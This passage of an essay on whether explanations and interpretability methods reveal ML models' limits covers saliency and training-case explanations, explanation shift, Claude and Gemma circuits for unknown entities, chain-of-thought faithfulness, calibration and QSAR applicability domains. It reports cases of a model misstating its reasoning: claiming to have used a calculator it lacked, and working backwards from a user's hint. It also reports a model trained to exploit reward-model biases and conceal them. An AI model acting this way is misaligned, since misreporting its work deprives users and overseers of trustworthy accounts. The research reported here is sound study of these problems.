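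TCAV had a more obvious limitation, because it tests only the concepts a user supplies. If the user supplied the tag as a concept, TCAV detected the network's reliance on it. If the user supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist or a finger joint, the results didn't differ detectably between spurious and normal networks.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had been warned about possible spurious cues. The median ratings were:

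| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. The researchers conclude that none of the methods were effective without a warning, since a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale. That seems slightly too harsh, because without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two the same. The explanations may have raised some doubt about the spurious model, though not enough to stop its deployment. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support a much stronger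 conclusion.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) answers Adebayo and colleagues in its subtitle, which claims that some post-hoc explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task.

More recent work uses language models to suggest the cues. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the segments of sound that explain a classifier's decisions. Several audio-language models describe each segment in words, and a language model then looks for concepts that recur in the descriptions. In tests on data with and without planted correlations, the method reliably uncovered cues the classifiers had learned, such as using laughter to predict applause. Users don't have to guess the cue beforehand or notice a pattern across hundreds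 of explanations.

*UNMASK* (2026) starts from the training texts instead of explanations. A language model reads batches of the texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that aren't logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a small test that software can run on any text. A second language model then makes edited versions of the texts so researchers can check whether each pattern changes the classifier's output.

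Both methods address the weakness that Adebayo and colleagues identified, because they list named candidates. The general argument still applies, because someone has to know that applause can occur without laughter. A language model may supply that knowledge from human writing, but this is likely to work better for laughter than for a subtle artefact of one hospital's scanner that nobody has written about. The captioning models must also be able to describe the cue. Adebayo and colleagues raised a similar concern about an earlier method that finds concepts by cutting images into segments, which they expected to find a tag but miss a blur.

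### Explanations that cite training cases

Some explanations list the training cases that mattered most for an output. These explanations seem better able to show the limits of a model's competence, because training cases come with real-world answers.

One way to find such cases is with influence functions. They estimate how much the error on a test case would change if a training case had counted slightly more during training:

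> influence of training case i on test case t = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of a case's error with respect to the model's parameters, so it describes how adjusting them would change that error. The matrix H describes how the total training error curves around the parameters' final values. Two cases influence each other strongly if similar adjustments would reduce both their errors.

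A dispatcher who asked about the 60 km trip might get a list of trips of 17, 19 and 20 km. Even without knowing how long a 60 km trip takes, the dispatcher could see that these are poor precedents and that the trip is unlike the training data. The list still wouldn't show whether the model's estimate was wrong, since the firm with the motorway would get the same list.

The comparison is harder with images. Adebayo and colleagues found that influential training images often contained the hospital tag if the test image did and the network relied on the tag. A user would have to test a tagged image and then notice the tags in the training images. The influential images also tended to belong to the same class as the test image, which could reassure the user that the network was working properly. In the study of 200 people, those who saw influential training images gave every model the same median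 rating.

This is only one test of one method. Influence functions take a lot of computation and can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers calculated them for a simpler model that imitated the network. The outputs of the two models had a correlation of 0.87. The explanations therefore applied to the simpler model, and the list of influential cases might have differed for the network itself.

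### Changes in explanations

A developer can also look for changes across many explanations. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) propose computing SHAP values for held-out cases from the original data and for new cases, then training a simple classifier to tell from an explanation which set its case came from. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the new cases affect the model much as the original ones do. If it does better, that effect has changed, and the classifier's weights indicate which features are responsible.

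Comparing SHAP values between the old and new data has some advantages over comparing the inputs directly. In one experiment, Mougan and colleagues generated two features that each kept the same distribution in the new data but became correlated with each other. Tests on one feature at a time found no significant difference (p = 0.33 and p = 0.60), while the same tests on the SHAP values found an overwhelming difference. In another experiment, they changed a feature that had no bearing on the right answer. A test of the inputs detected the change, but the SHAP values and the outputs stayed the same.

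Comparing explanations is also more sensitive than comparing outputs. SHAP values add up to the output minus a fixed average, so cases with different outputs always have different SHAP values, but cases with the same output can have different SHAP values too. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂ and the model has learned this exactly. In the old data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The distribution of outputs stays the same, but each feature's SHAP values change.

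Mougan and colleagues present this as a strength, because the method detects a change that does not show in the outputs. But *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats the example and specifies that the right answer in the new data is still x₁ + x₂. The model is therefore as accurate as before, and a developer who took the change in explanations as a sign of failure would be wrong.

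The method can also miss a failure. If the city lowers its speed limits, the same trips will take longer, but the model's estimates and explanations won't change. This is called concept shift, and Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect it without new cases whose right answers are known. For the same reason, they don't claim to predict how much accuracy a model will lose. The general argument applies here too, except that the right answers change over time instead of between regions.

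In a test of the method on real data, a model was trained on Californian census records from 2014 to predict whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then applied to 2018 records from California and elsewhere. The explanations of its predictions changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where the biggest change involved citizenship status. A developer could use these differences to decide where to collect correct answers first.

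The method judges a batch of new cases, which is a drawback for anyone interested in a single output. Mougan and colleagues used models built from decision trees, which compare each feature with fixed thresholds. Suppose the courier firm had such a model and its highest threshold for distance was 19 km. A 60 km trip would pass the same tests as an otherwise identical 20 km trip, so it would get the same estimate and the same SHAP values. The explanation for the 60 km trip would look normal, and only a batch with an unusual number of such explanations would stand out.

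Other properties of an explanation may work better for single cases. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) explains a network's output with a set of pixels that provably fixes that output, however much the other pixels change within a stated limit. The experiments took networks trained on handwritten digits and tested them on digits, traffic signs and ordinary photographs. The number of pixels in the explanation separated digits from the other images better than the network's highest class probability did. This suggests that explanations can help identify unfamiliar inputs, although traffic signs are much easier to tell from digits than one hospital's X-rays are from another's.

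### Do rules make a network look more capable?

The worry so far has been that explanations reveal too little about a model's limits. Elton (2020) argues in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* that they can also hide those limits by making a network appear to have learned a general rule.

Elton's argument starts from double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its error on test data first falls, then rises as the model starts to fit the noise in the training data. If the model keeps growing, the error falls again, which textbooks used to leave out. Elton takes this to show that large networks work by interpolation, fitting a smooth curve through or close to the training points.

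He illustrates this with an example from Hasson and colleagues, in which a flexible model fits noisy points along a parabola. The model's outputs follow the curve closely, but each depends only on nearby points, and the model hasn't extracted the rule that y is proportional to x². It would fit just as well if the parabola turned into a sine wave. Someone who explained its outputs within the range of the data with "y is proportional to x²" would be right about that range, but would also expect the model to continue along the parabola beyond the last point, where it has no data to follow.

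Elton suspects that something similar happened with a network he helped train to find the L1 vertebra in CT scans. A radiologist finds L1 by moving down the spine to the last vertebra with ribs and taking the next one. The network tended to be brittle, so Elton thinks it probably used a different method, such as looking for a bright object just above the kidneys. An explanation that highlighted the right vertebra would fit both methods, and a reader would naturally assume that the network used the radiologist's.

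The step from double descent to interpolation is the weak part of this argument. Elton mentions that theorists also found double descent in a single-layer perceptron, which applies one weighted sum to every input and doesn't rely on nearby cases. So double descent alone doesn't show how a network arrives at its outputs. But his warning about explanations doesn't depend on that step. Whatever the mechanism, a rule that matches a network within some range provides no evidence of what the network does outside it, and stating the rule in familiar terms encourages people to assume that it still holds there. The warning light Elton proposes for inputs outside the training distribution would have to come from something other than the rule.

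His claim that networks have no hope of extrapolating also depends on what "extrapolating" means. If trip length is the only feature and the training trips were 1 to 20 km long, a model interpolates within that range and extrapolates outside it. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, use the standard generalisation to many features. A model interpolates if the new case lies in the convex hull of the training data, meaning that some weighted average of training cases would reproduce it exactly. Otherwise, it extrapolates.

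A case can fall outside the hull even if each of its features is ordinary. Yousefzadeh and Cao describe a medical model whose training data covers patients aged 25 to 60, but only ages 30 to 40 for Hispanic patients. The model has to extrapolate for a 50-year-old Hispanic patient, even though it has training data on people of that age and on Hispanic people.

This happens very often when there are many features. Suppose a model has 1,000 training cases and its features are independent and continuous. A new case from the same source has a 99.8% chance of falling between the lowest and highest training values on any one feature. The chance falls to 82% for all of 100 features and 14% for all of 1,000. The hull is smaller than the box formed by these ranges, so even fewer cases fall inside it. Yousefzadeh and Cao cite Balestriero and colleagues, who concluded that learning almost always amounts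 to extrapolation with more than 100 dimensions. Yousefzadeh and Cao themselves found considerable extrapolation in a dataset with only 23 dimensions and over a million cases.

On this definition, an image classifier extrapolates on nearly all new photographs, and it often classifies them correctly. Elton seems to mean something else by extrapolation, since his claim would otherwise be false and he writes of inputs outside the training distribution. Yousefzadeh and Cao emphasise that a case outside the hull needn't be out-of-distribution. For example, an ordinary photograph of a dog can lie outside the hull of a million others. Conversely, if a courier firm's records covered only trips of 1 to 5 km and 15 to 20 km, a 10 km trip would be inside the hull but unlike anything in the data.

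The disagreement matters for explanations because both sides want users to know when a model extrapolates, but they apply the word to different cases. A warning based on the hull would appear so often for images that users would soon ignore it. Yousefzadeh and Cao therefore recommend reporting how far a case lies outside the hull and in which features. They find the closest point in the hull and compare it with the case. For the 60 km trip, the closest point is 20 km, so users would learn that the trip is 40 km longer than any in the training data. This is more informative than the explanation that extra distance makes no difference, and a dispatcher could act on it without knowing the true time. But the calculation uses only the training data and the new case, so the report would be the same for every model trained on those records, however well it estimated long trips.

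## Do the internals and self-explanations of language models show what they cannot do?

Developers can also look for a particular model's limits in the computation between its input and output. Much of this work is on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Users can also ask a language model how sure it is or how it reached an answer, which gives them a kind of evidence they can't get from the courier firm's model.

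A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the lists in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and other components process each list separately. The final list gives a probability for every possible next token. Activations depend only on the model and the text, so, like an explanation, they can't prove an answer wrong. But some activations might tend to accompany wrong answers, and researchers who know the right answers can look for them.

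### Criteria for a mechanistic explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the steps by which a network gets from its input to its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four criteria for its explanations:

- Model-level: the explanation is about the network and the probabilities it gives to the next token. It isn't about the wider system, which may also search the web or combine several models.
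- Ontic: everything the explanation mentions exists. "The aether pushed a bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" fails because there is no aether.
- Causal-mechanistic: the explanation follows the causes from start to finish without gaps. "The rod got longer because all metals expand when heated" cites a law but leaves out the mechanism, which is that hotter atoms vibrate more and so sit further apart.
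- Falsifiable: in the usual sense of the word, some experiment could show the explanation to be wrong.

An example from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, comes close to meeting all four. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They proposed that activations representing Dallas produce activations representing Texas, which combine with "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas activations with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had still answered "Austin", that would have been evidence against the explanation. The explanation is incomplete because the model also uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside these two steps.

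In earlier sections, an explanation was faithful if its outputs matched the model's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness. Their stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, also requires the intermediate results that the explanation gives for each layer to closely match the model's activations there. A program that multiplies 8 by 3 and one that adds 8 three times both output 24, but a description of one would be explanatorily unfaithful to the other.

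Their definition applies to a stated distribution of inputs, so in principle a mechanistic explanation comes with a range of inputs it covers. It also needs a tolerance, and here they quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision".

Every network has at least one perfectly faithful explanation of each output, a record of every calculation that led to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation and say it is rarely a good one. Like the list of weights that Erasmus and colleagues proposed, it is too long to be useful. Researchers therefore have to simplify it and then find out where the simplified account holds.

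Studying a model's mechanisms may show more about what it cannot do than testing it does, because nobody can test every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation based only on inputs and outputs will leave out large regions of the input space or lump different cases together, so it is likely to be inadequate for unfamiliar inputs. Knowing the mechanism might help people predict where a model will fail, just as knowing about vitamin C helped them predict which lemon juice would fail to prevent scurvy.

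### A signal for unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for activations that distinguish names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a list of activations x as a sum of a few fixed patterns:

> x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a pattern, each a is the strength of its pattern, and b is a constant. Of the many thousands of patterns, only a few have a strength above zero for any one token. Researchers call the patterns features. They are inside the network, unlike input features such as the length of a trip.

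Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and tested what Google's Gemma 2 models could recall about them. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Each feature then received a score:

> separation = share of unknown names on which the feature is active − share of known names on which it is active

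A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find a general signal, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four kinds of name and chose the feature for which this was highest. The features that did best on this measure were in the middle layers. The chosen feature was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", on a made-up player called Wilson Brown and on the non-existent film "20 Angry Men". Another feature was active mainly on known names. The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were more active on these titles and the "known" features less, although some titles may have appeared in the training data anyway.

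So far this is a correlation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for treating activations as representing something. The activations must carry information about that thing, the model must use the information, and it must be possible to make the model wrong about the thing by changing the activations. Ferrando and colleagues ran experiments that bear on the last two conditions.

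Experiments on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B tested whether the model uses the signal. Editing the weights so that no layer could write the "unknown" pattern into the activations made the model refuse far fewer questions about unknown names. Adding the pattern artificially made it refuse almost all of 100 such questions, and could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

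The edited weights are better evidence than the added patterns. The researchers added the patterns at about twice the overall size of the normal activations, and such a large addition can show what a pattern can do without showing how much it normally does. They compared this with adding random features to rule out that any large disturbance causes refusals.

Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. When Gemma recalls a fact, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads read facts from that token and copy them to where the answer will go. These heads attend more to known names. Adding the "unknown" pattern reduced their attention even when the name was known, and adding the "known" pattern increased it. The signal therefore affects both whether the model answers and how well it can retrieve facts.

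### How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku and described more of the steps around it. They built a replacement model with 30 million features that approximately reproduces the original's activations, and used it to graph which features affect which others for a given prompt. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by changing that model's activations.

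They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't know. Their account of what happens is:

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen "can't answer".
3. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport, but "can't answer" outweighs them and the model apologises.
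4. If the name is Michael Jordan instead, features specific to him activate "known answer" features. These suppress both "unknown name" and "can't answer", so the model replies "Basketball".

Refusing is therefore the default, and recognising a name switches it off. Chatbots get this default from later training. When Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a sentence to complete outside the conversation format, it wrote that Batkin plays pickleball.

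The same mechanism can fail. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan. The researchers think the model recognised Karpathy's name and that this suppressed the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a paper. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, the model said it couldn't confidently name one.

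| Person in the question | Change to the activations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | "Known answer" strengthened | The model names an apparently random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan | "Known answer" weakened | It sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | "Unknown name" strengthened | This isn't enough to cause a refusal |
| Josh Batson | "Known answer" strengthened | It invents an answer |
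| Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" strongly weakened | It eventually refuses |

Most of these results support the account, but the middle one doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues also needed changes that were large compared with the normal activations, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are ones that worked. Both teams studied models from 2024, which developers have since replaced with much more capable ones that may not use the same circuit.

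Even if they do, the Karpathy example shows why the signal is an unreliable guide to competence. It responds to whether a name is familiar, but a user needs to know whether the model can answer the question. Familiarity and the ability to answer usually go together, which may be why training produced a mechanism that relies on familiarity. The exceptions are people the model has often read about but whose work it can't recall in detail.

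In a further experiment, Ferrando and colleagues compared right and wrong answers instead of known and unknown names, which is closer to what a user needs. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, they found a feature whose activation just before the answer tended to differ depending on whether the answer was right. In ordinary text, this feature is active on phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

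The feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 73.2 out of 100. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, it ranks them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a cut-off chosen on separate questions, it got an F1 score of 72, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of answers that should be flagged that were). If half of the answers were wrong, flagging all of them would score 67, only 5 points lower. The feature could help a developer decide which answers to check, but a user couldn't rely on it alone.

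The researchers needed facts from Wikidata to find the feature, so the experiment is consistent with the claim that activations alone can't prove an answer wrong.

### Simplified accounts on unfamiliar data

A mechanistic account that describes a network well on familiar inputs may fail on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by turning simplified accounts into working models and comparing them with the original models on new data.

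Friedman and colleagues' main task was matching brackets. In "([{", the next closing bracket has to be "}", because the curly bracket is the most recent one still open. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, so it is 1 after "(", 2 after "[" and 3 after "{". The researchers trained small two-layer networks on sequences with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The first layer calculated the depth at each position, and the second used it to find the bracket that needed closing.

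The networks were perfect on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, and nearly perfect on new patterns. Their accuracy fell to about 75% on sequences nested more deeply than those in training.

The researchers then simplified the second layer using a common method for interpreting attention heads. A head chooses which tokens to read from by comparing lists of numbers, and the method keeps only the few directions in which these lists vary most. With just four directions, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original still got nearly all of them right, but the simplified network often differed from it, so anyone who relied on the simplified network would have underestimated the original.

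They suggest that the simplified versions keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth, but lose finer detail. In "([{", knowing only whether a depth is odd or even is enough to tell "[" from "{", but not "(" from "{". The coarse information may be enough on familiar sequences, so a test on those sequences doesn't reveal the loss.

A different simplification erred in the other direction. The original head attends to several brackets but mostly to one, and Friedman and colleagues made it attend only to that one. The simplified network closely matched the original on both familiar and new patterns, but did slightly better on deeper nesting. Someone using it to predict the original's limits would have been too optimistic, which is more dangerous than being too pessimistic.

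They repeated the first kind of simplification on four-layer networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java code did not worsen the match. The gap was larger for predictions that need an exact match, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the code. For repeated names, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages.

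These networks are tiny compared with a chatbot, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They expect simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps, but didn't test this. Fitting the simplification on a wider range of data might reduce the gaps, though the simplification could still drop information that is faint in the activations but important on rare inputs.

The results weaken Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument that an explanation is probably close to how a network works if it predicts the network's activations very well at every layer. Their argument adapts the "no miracles" argument from philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't roughly true. The four-direction account predicted the head's attention and the network's outputs well on familiar patterns, but it could do so without being close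 to how the network works, because it had kept what mattered for those patterns. The argument is stronger if the explanation also succeeds on kinds of input that played no part in constructing it.

### Flagging inputs that the explanation doesn't cover

If an explanation of a model's normal behaviour holds only for a limited range of inputs, developers could treat its failure on a new input as a warning. This is the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection. A developer first explains how the model produces its outputs on a set of trusted inputs. For each new input, software then checks whether the same explanation accounts for the output and flags the input if it doesn't, even if the output looks ordinary.

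Suppose a chatbot normally answers questions about a company's accounts by adding up figures in a document. If it gives a total for a new document without using that document's figures, the total may look just as plausible, but the usual explanation no longer applies and a person should check the total.

Nobody has a complete explanation of a large model's normal behaviour, so researchers test simpler ways to detect departures from it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained detectors on a model's internal activations to flag inputs that differ substantially from those in the training environment. They tried many combinations of activations and scoring rules on deliberately "quirky" models. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous inputs well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.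 They conclude that the technique may be useful in low-stakes settings, and that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

No detector is generally effective, which makes unknown limits very hard to find. A developer who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect can't choose the detector that works for it.

Even a perfect detector would flag something other than error. On Friedman and colleagues' new bracket patterns, the four-direction account stopped matching the network while the network was still right, so a detector based on that account would have raised false alarms. A detector can also miss errors. The courier model made of decision trees handles a 60 km trip by the same steps as a 20 km trip, so the detector has nothing to flag.

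### Written reasoning

Language models often write a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. A reader could use these steps to spot a weak answer if the steps describe how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues compared the written steps with the internal ones in three cases.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a calculation. The graph showed that it derived this from the square root of 64, which matched its written reasoning.

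In another example, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph contained no sign of a calculation. The researchers concluded that the model was probably guessing, though they couldn't rule out steps their method had missed.

In the last case, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user mentioned getting 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but internally it had divided the user's 4 by 5. The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so 0.8 looks reasonable even to someone with a rough idea of the answer.

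The researchers tested this account by weakening the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5", and weakening each one moved the model away from 0.8. They also changed the user's suggested answer. For the cosine, the written reasoning always ended at the user's suggestion, but for the square root the model kept getting 8 from 64 and reached the correct answer. Anyone can run this second test on a chatbot without seeing its activations.

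In both cosine cases, the written reasoning hid a limit. An accurate account would have been "I can't calculate this, so I guessed" or "I worked backwards from your answer". A user who knew that the model had no calculator could have caught the guess, but nothing in the text showed that the model had worked backwards.

Three examples are too few to show how often this happens, and Lindsey and colleagues chose prompts for which they already had a good guess about the result. They also couldn't explain why the model used the hint, because their graphs don't show why attention heads attend to some tokens and not others.

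Results on medical questions were more mixed. When the researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, the model suggested asking about visual disturbances and gave preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as the reason. Features for preeclampsia were active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers weakened them, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a bile duct problem. The stated reason was therefore a real cause of the original suggestion. For a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain and wrote that the answer would help identify an acute heart condition. In this case, it was unclear from the graph whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses as its explanation implied.

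Training can also teach a model to leave a cause out of its explanations. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the software that scores answers during training. One supposed bias was that the software gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The training also penalised the model for mentioning these biases, so it did not disclose them when asked and would not have cited them to explain why it added such a verse. Weakening the model's internal features for the biases cut the probability that it would begin the verse from about 48% to about 12%.

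Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that models don't reliably and faithfully describe the process behind their outputs. They cite four studies, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Yanda Chen and colleagues, and suggest treating written reasoning as "epiphenomenal", a by-product with no effect on the answer. This goes too far for reasoning that comes before the answer. The model reads its own earlier text as it continues, so a number it has written down can affect the next step even if the number came from the user's hint. A written step can therefore help produce the answer even when the model misreports where that step came from.

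### Stated confidence

Users can also ask a model how sure it is, which avoids the need for an accurate account of its reasoning. Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right:

> P(the answer is correct | the model states confidence p) = p

If a chatbot claims 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and 60 are correct, it is overconfident. If it claims 60% each time, it is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the 40 wrong answers. For that, its confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

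Ferrando and colleagues tested a simple form of stated confidence by asking Gemma 2 models "Are you sure you know" a given player, film, song or city, and comparing the scores the models gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. "Yes" scored higher even for names in the unknown group, about which the models had got every tested fact wrong. Adding the "unknown" pattern to prompts about known names lowered the score for "Yes" relative to "No", and adding the "known" pattern to prompts about unknown names raised it slightly.

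The internal signal therefore influences the model's answers about its knowledge, but not enough to overcome the bias. If the model leans towards "Yes" less strongly for unknown names, a developer might be able to correct for the bias by requiring a larger gap between the two scores before accepting a "Yes". A user who sees only the word "Yes" can't make this correction.

A correction of this kind, like any measurement of calibration, depends on the questions used to make it. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 90% of questions about films and 50% of questions about songs, and always says it is 70% sure. It would be perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of each. But someone who asked only about songs would find it wrong half the time, and the developer would discover this only by scoring the song answers separately.

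## How can a model's limits be measured and stated directly?

Scoring a chatbot's answers about songs separately from its other answers measures part of its domain of competence without explaining any of the answers. Chemists who predict the properties of molecules have made this kind of measurement for decades, partly because regulators ask for it.

### The applicability domain in chemistry

A QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationship) is a model that predicts what a chemical does, such as how toxic it is to fish, from descriptors, which are numbers such as the chemical's molecular weight. Under the EU's main law on chemicals, a company can sometimes submit such predictions when it lacks experimental data, but it must justify the model.

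In November 2004, the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of industrialised countries, agreed on what a model should come with. The list in the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* has five items:

- a defined endpoint, which is the effect that the model predicts
- an unambiguous algorithm
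- a defined domain of applicability
- appropriate measures of how well the model fits its data and predicts new cases
- "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible"

Developers have to define the model's domain, but they have to provide an interpretation only if they can find one. Explainable AI has done the reverse, developing many methods for explaining an output but few for stating where the model works. Elton finds it remarkable that the rest of machine learning has made so little use of the chemists' methods.

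The OECD's 2007 guidance defines the applicability domain as the chemicals and responses for which a model predicts with a given reliability. This is nearly the same as a domain of competence, but most of the methods in the guidance measure how similar a new chemical is to the training chemicals, and similarity is only evidence of reliability.

The simplest method checks whether each of a new compound's descriptors lies between that descriptor's lowest and highest values in the training data. Suppose a chemist knows how strongly ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol act as narcotics, and fits a line relating this effect to molecular weight. Pentanol's weight is between butanol's and hexanol's, so the chemist can use the line for pentanol. Methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier, so both are outside the domain, although they belong to the same chemical family.

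Other methods measure the distance from a new chemical to the centre of the training data. The most common of these in QSAR work is leverage. With one descriptor x and n training chemicals, it is

> h(x) = 1/n + (x − mean)² / (sum of the training values' squared distances from the mean)

If the training values are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, their mean is 5.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 82.5, so the leverage at x is 0.1 + (x − 5.5)²/82.5. When a straight line is fitted to these data, noise in the measurements makes the line's height uncertain, and the variance of that height is proportional to the leverage. At x = 12, the variance is about six times as large as at the centre, and the standard error is about two and a half times as large.

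The usual cut-off is three times the average leverage of the training chemicals. That average is the number of fitted parameters divided by n, the number of training chemicals. A line has two parameters, a slope and an intercept, so the average here is 2/10 and the cut-off is 0.6.

| Descriptor value | Inside the range 1 to 10? | Leverage | Below the cut-off of 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Yes | 0.10 | Yes |
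| 10 | Yes | 0.35 | Yes |
| 11 | No | 0.47 | Yes |
| 12 | No | 0.61 | No |

The two methods give different results for a chemical at 11. Leverage puts the domain at about −0.9 to 11.9, because a straight line fitted to these values is still fairly well determined a little beyond them. But leverage can't show whether the true relationship is still straight at 11, because its formula doesn't include the measured effects.

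(The cut-off is also easy to miscalculate. The OECD writes it as 3p/n, where p is the number of descriptors plus one. *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* writes it as 3(p + 1)/n, where p is the number of descriptors. Both give 0.6 here, but someone who mixed them up would get 0.3 or 0.9.)

Leverage, the range and the convex hull, discussed earlier, all ignore gaps in the training data. Suppose the training values are 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10. A chemical at 5.5 is inside the range and has the lowest possible leverage, although the nearest training chemical is 2.5 away. A rule that requires a training chemical within 1.5 would reject it and accept a chemical at 11, while a range check would do the opposite.

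Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, prefer to estimate the density of the training data. Their method centres a kernel, a function that peaks at a point and falls off with distance, on each training point and adds the kernels together. A new case is inside the domain if the sum at its location is above a threshold. This method detects gaps in the training data and allows the domain to have several separate regions, but someone has to choose the kernel width and the threshold.

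### How much the method matters

Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, applied ten methods to the same models and chemicals. The models predict how much a chemical builds up in living things, using five descriptors and 378 training chemicals. These are some of the results for one model on 108 chemicals from a different source. Q² measures accuracy, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the training average.

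| Method | Chemicals rejected | Q² for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.62 |
| Range of each descriptor | 2 | 0.68 |
| Distance from the centre | 12 | 0.72 |
| Convex hull | 31 | 0.72 |
| Density | 46 | 0.77 |

Rejecting more chemicals generally made the model's predictions more accurate for those that remained, but the hull rejected 19 more than the distance method for hardly any gain. Of 95 chemicals more like the training data, the hull rejected 22, and the model predicted those slightly better than the ones the hull accepted. Some methods also rejected chemicals that the model had predicted well.

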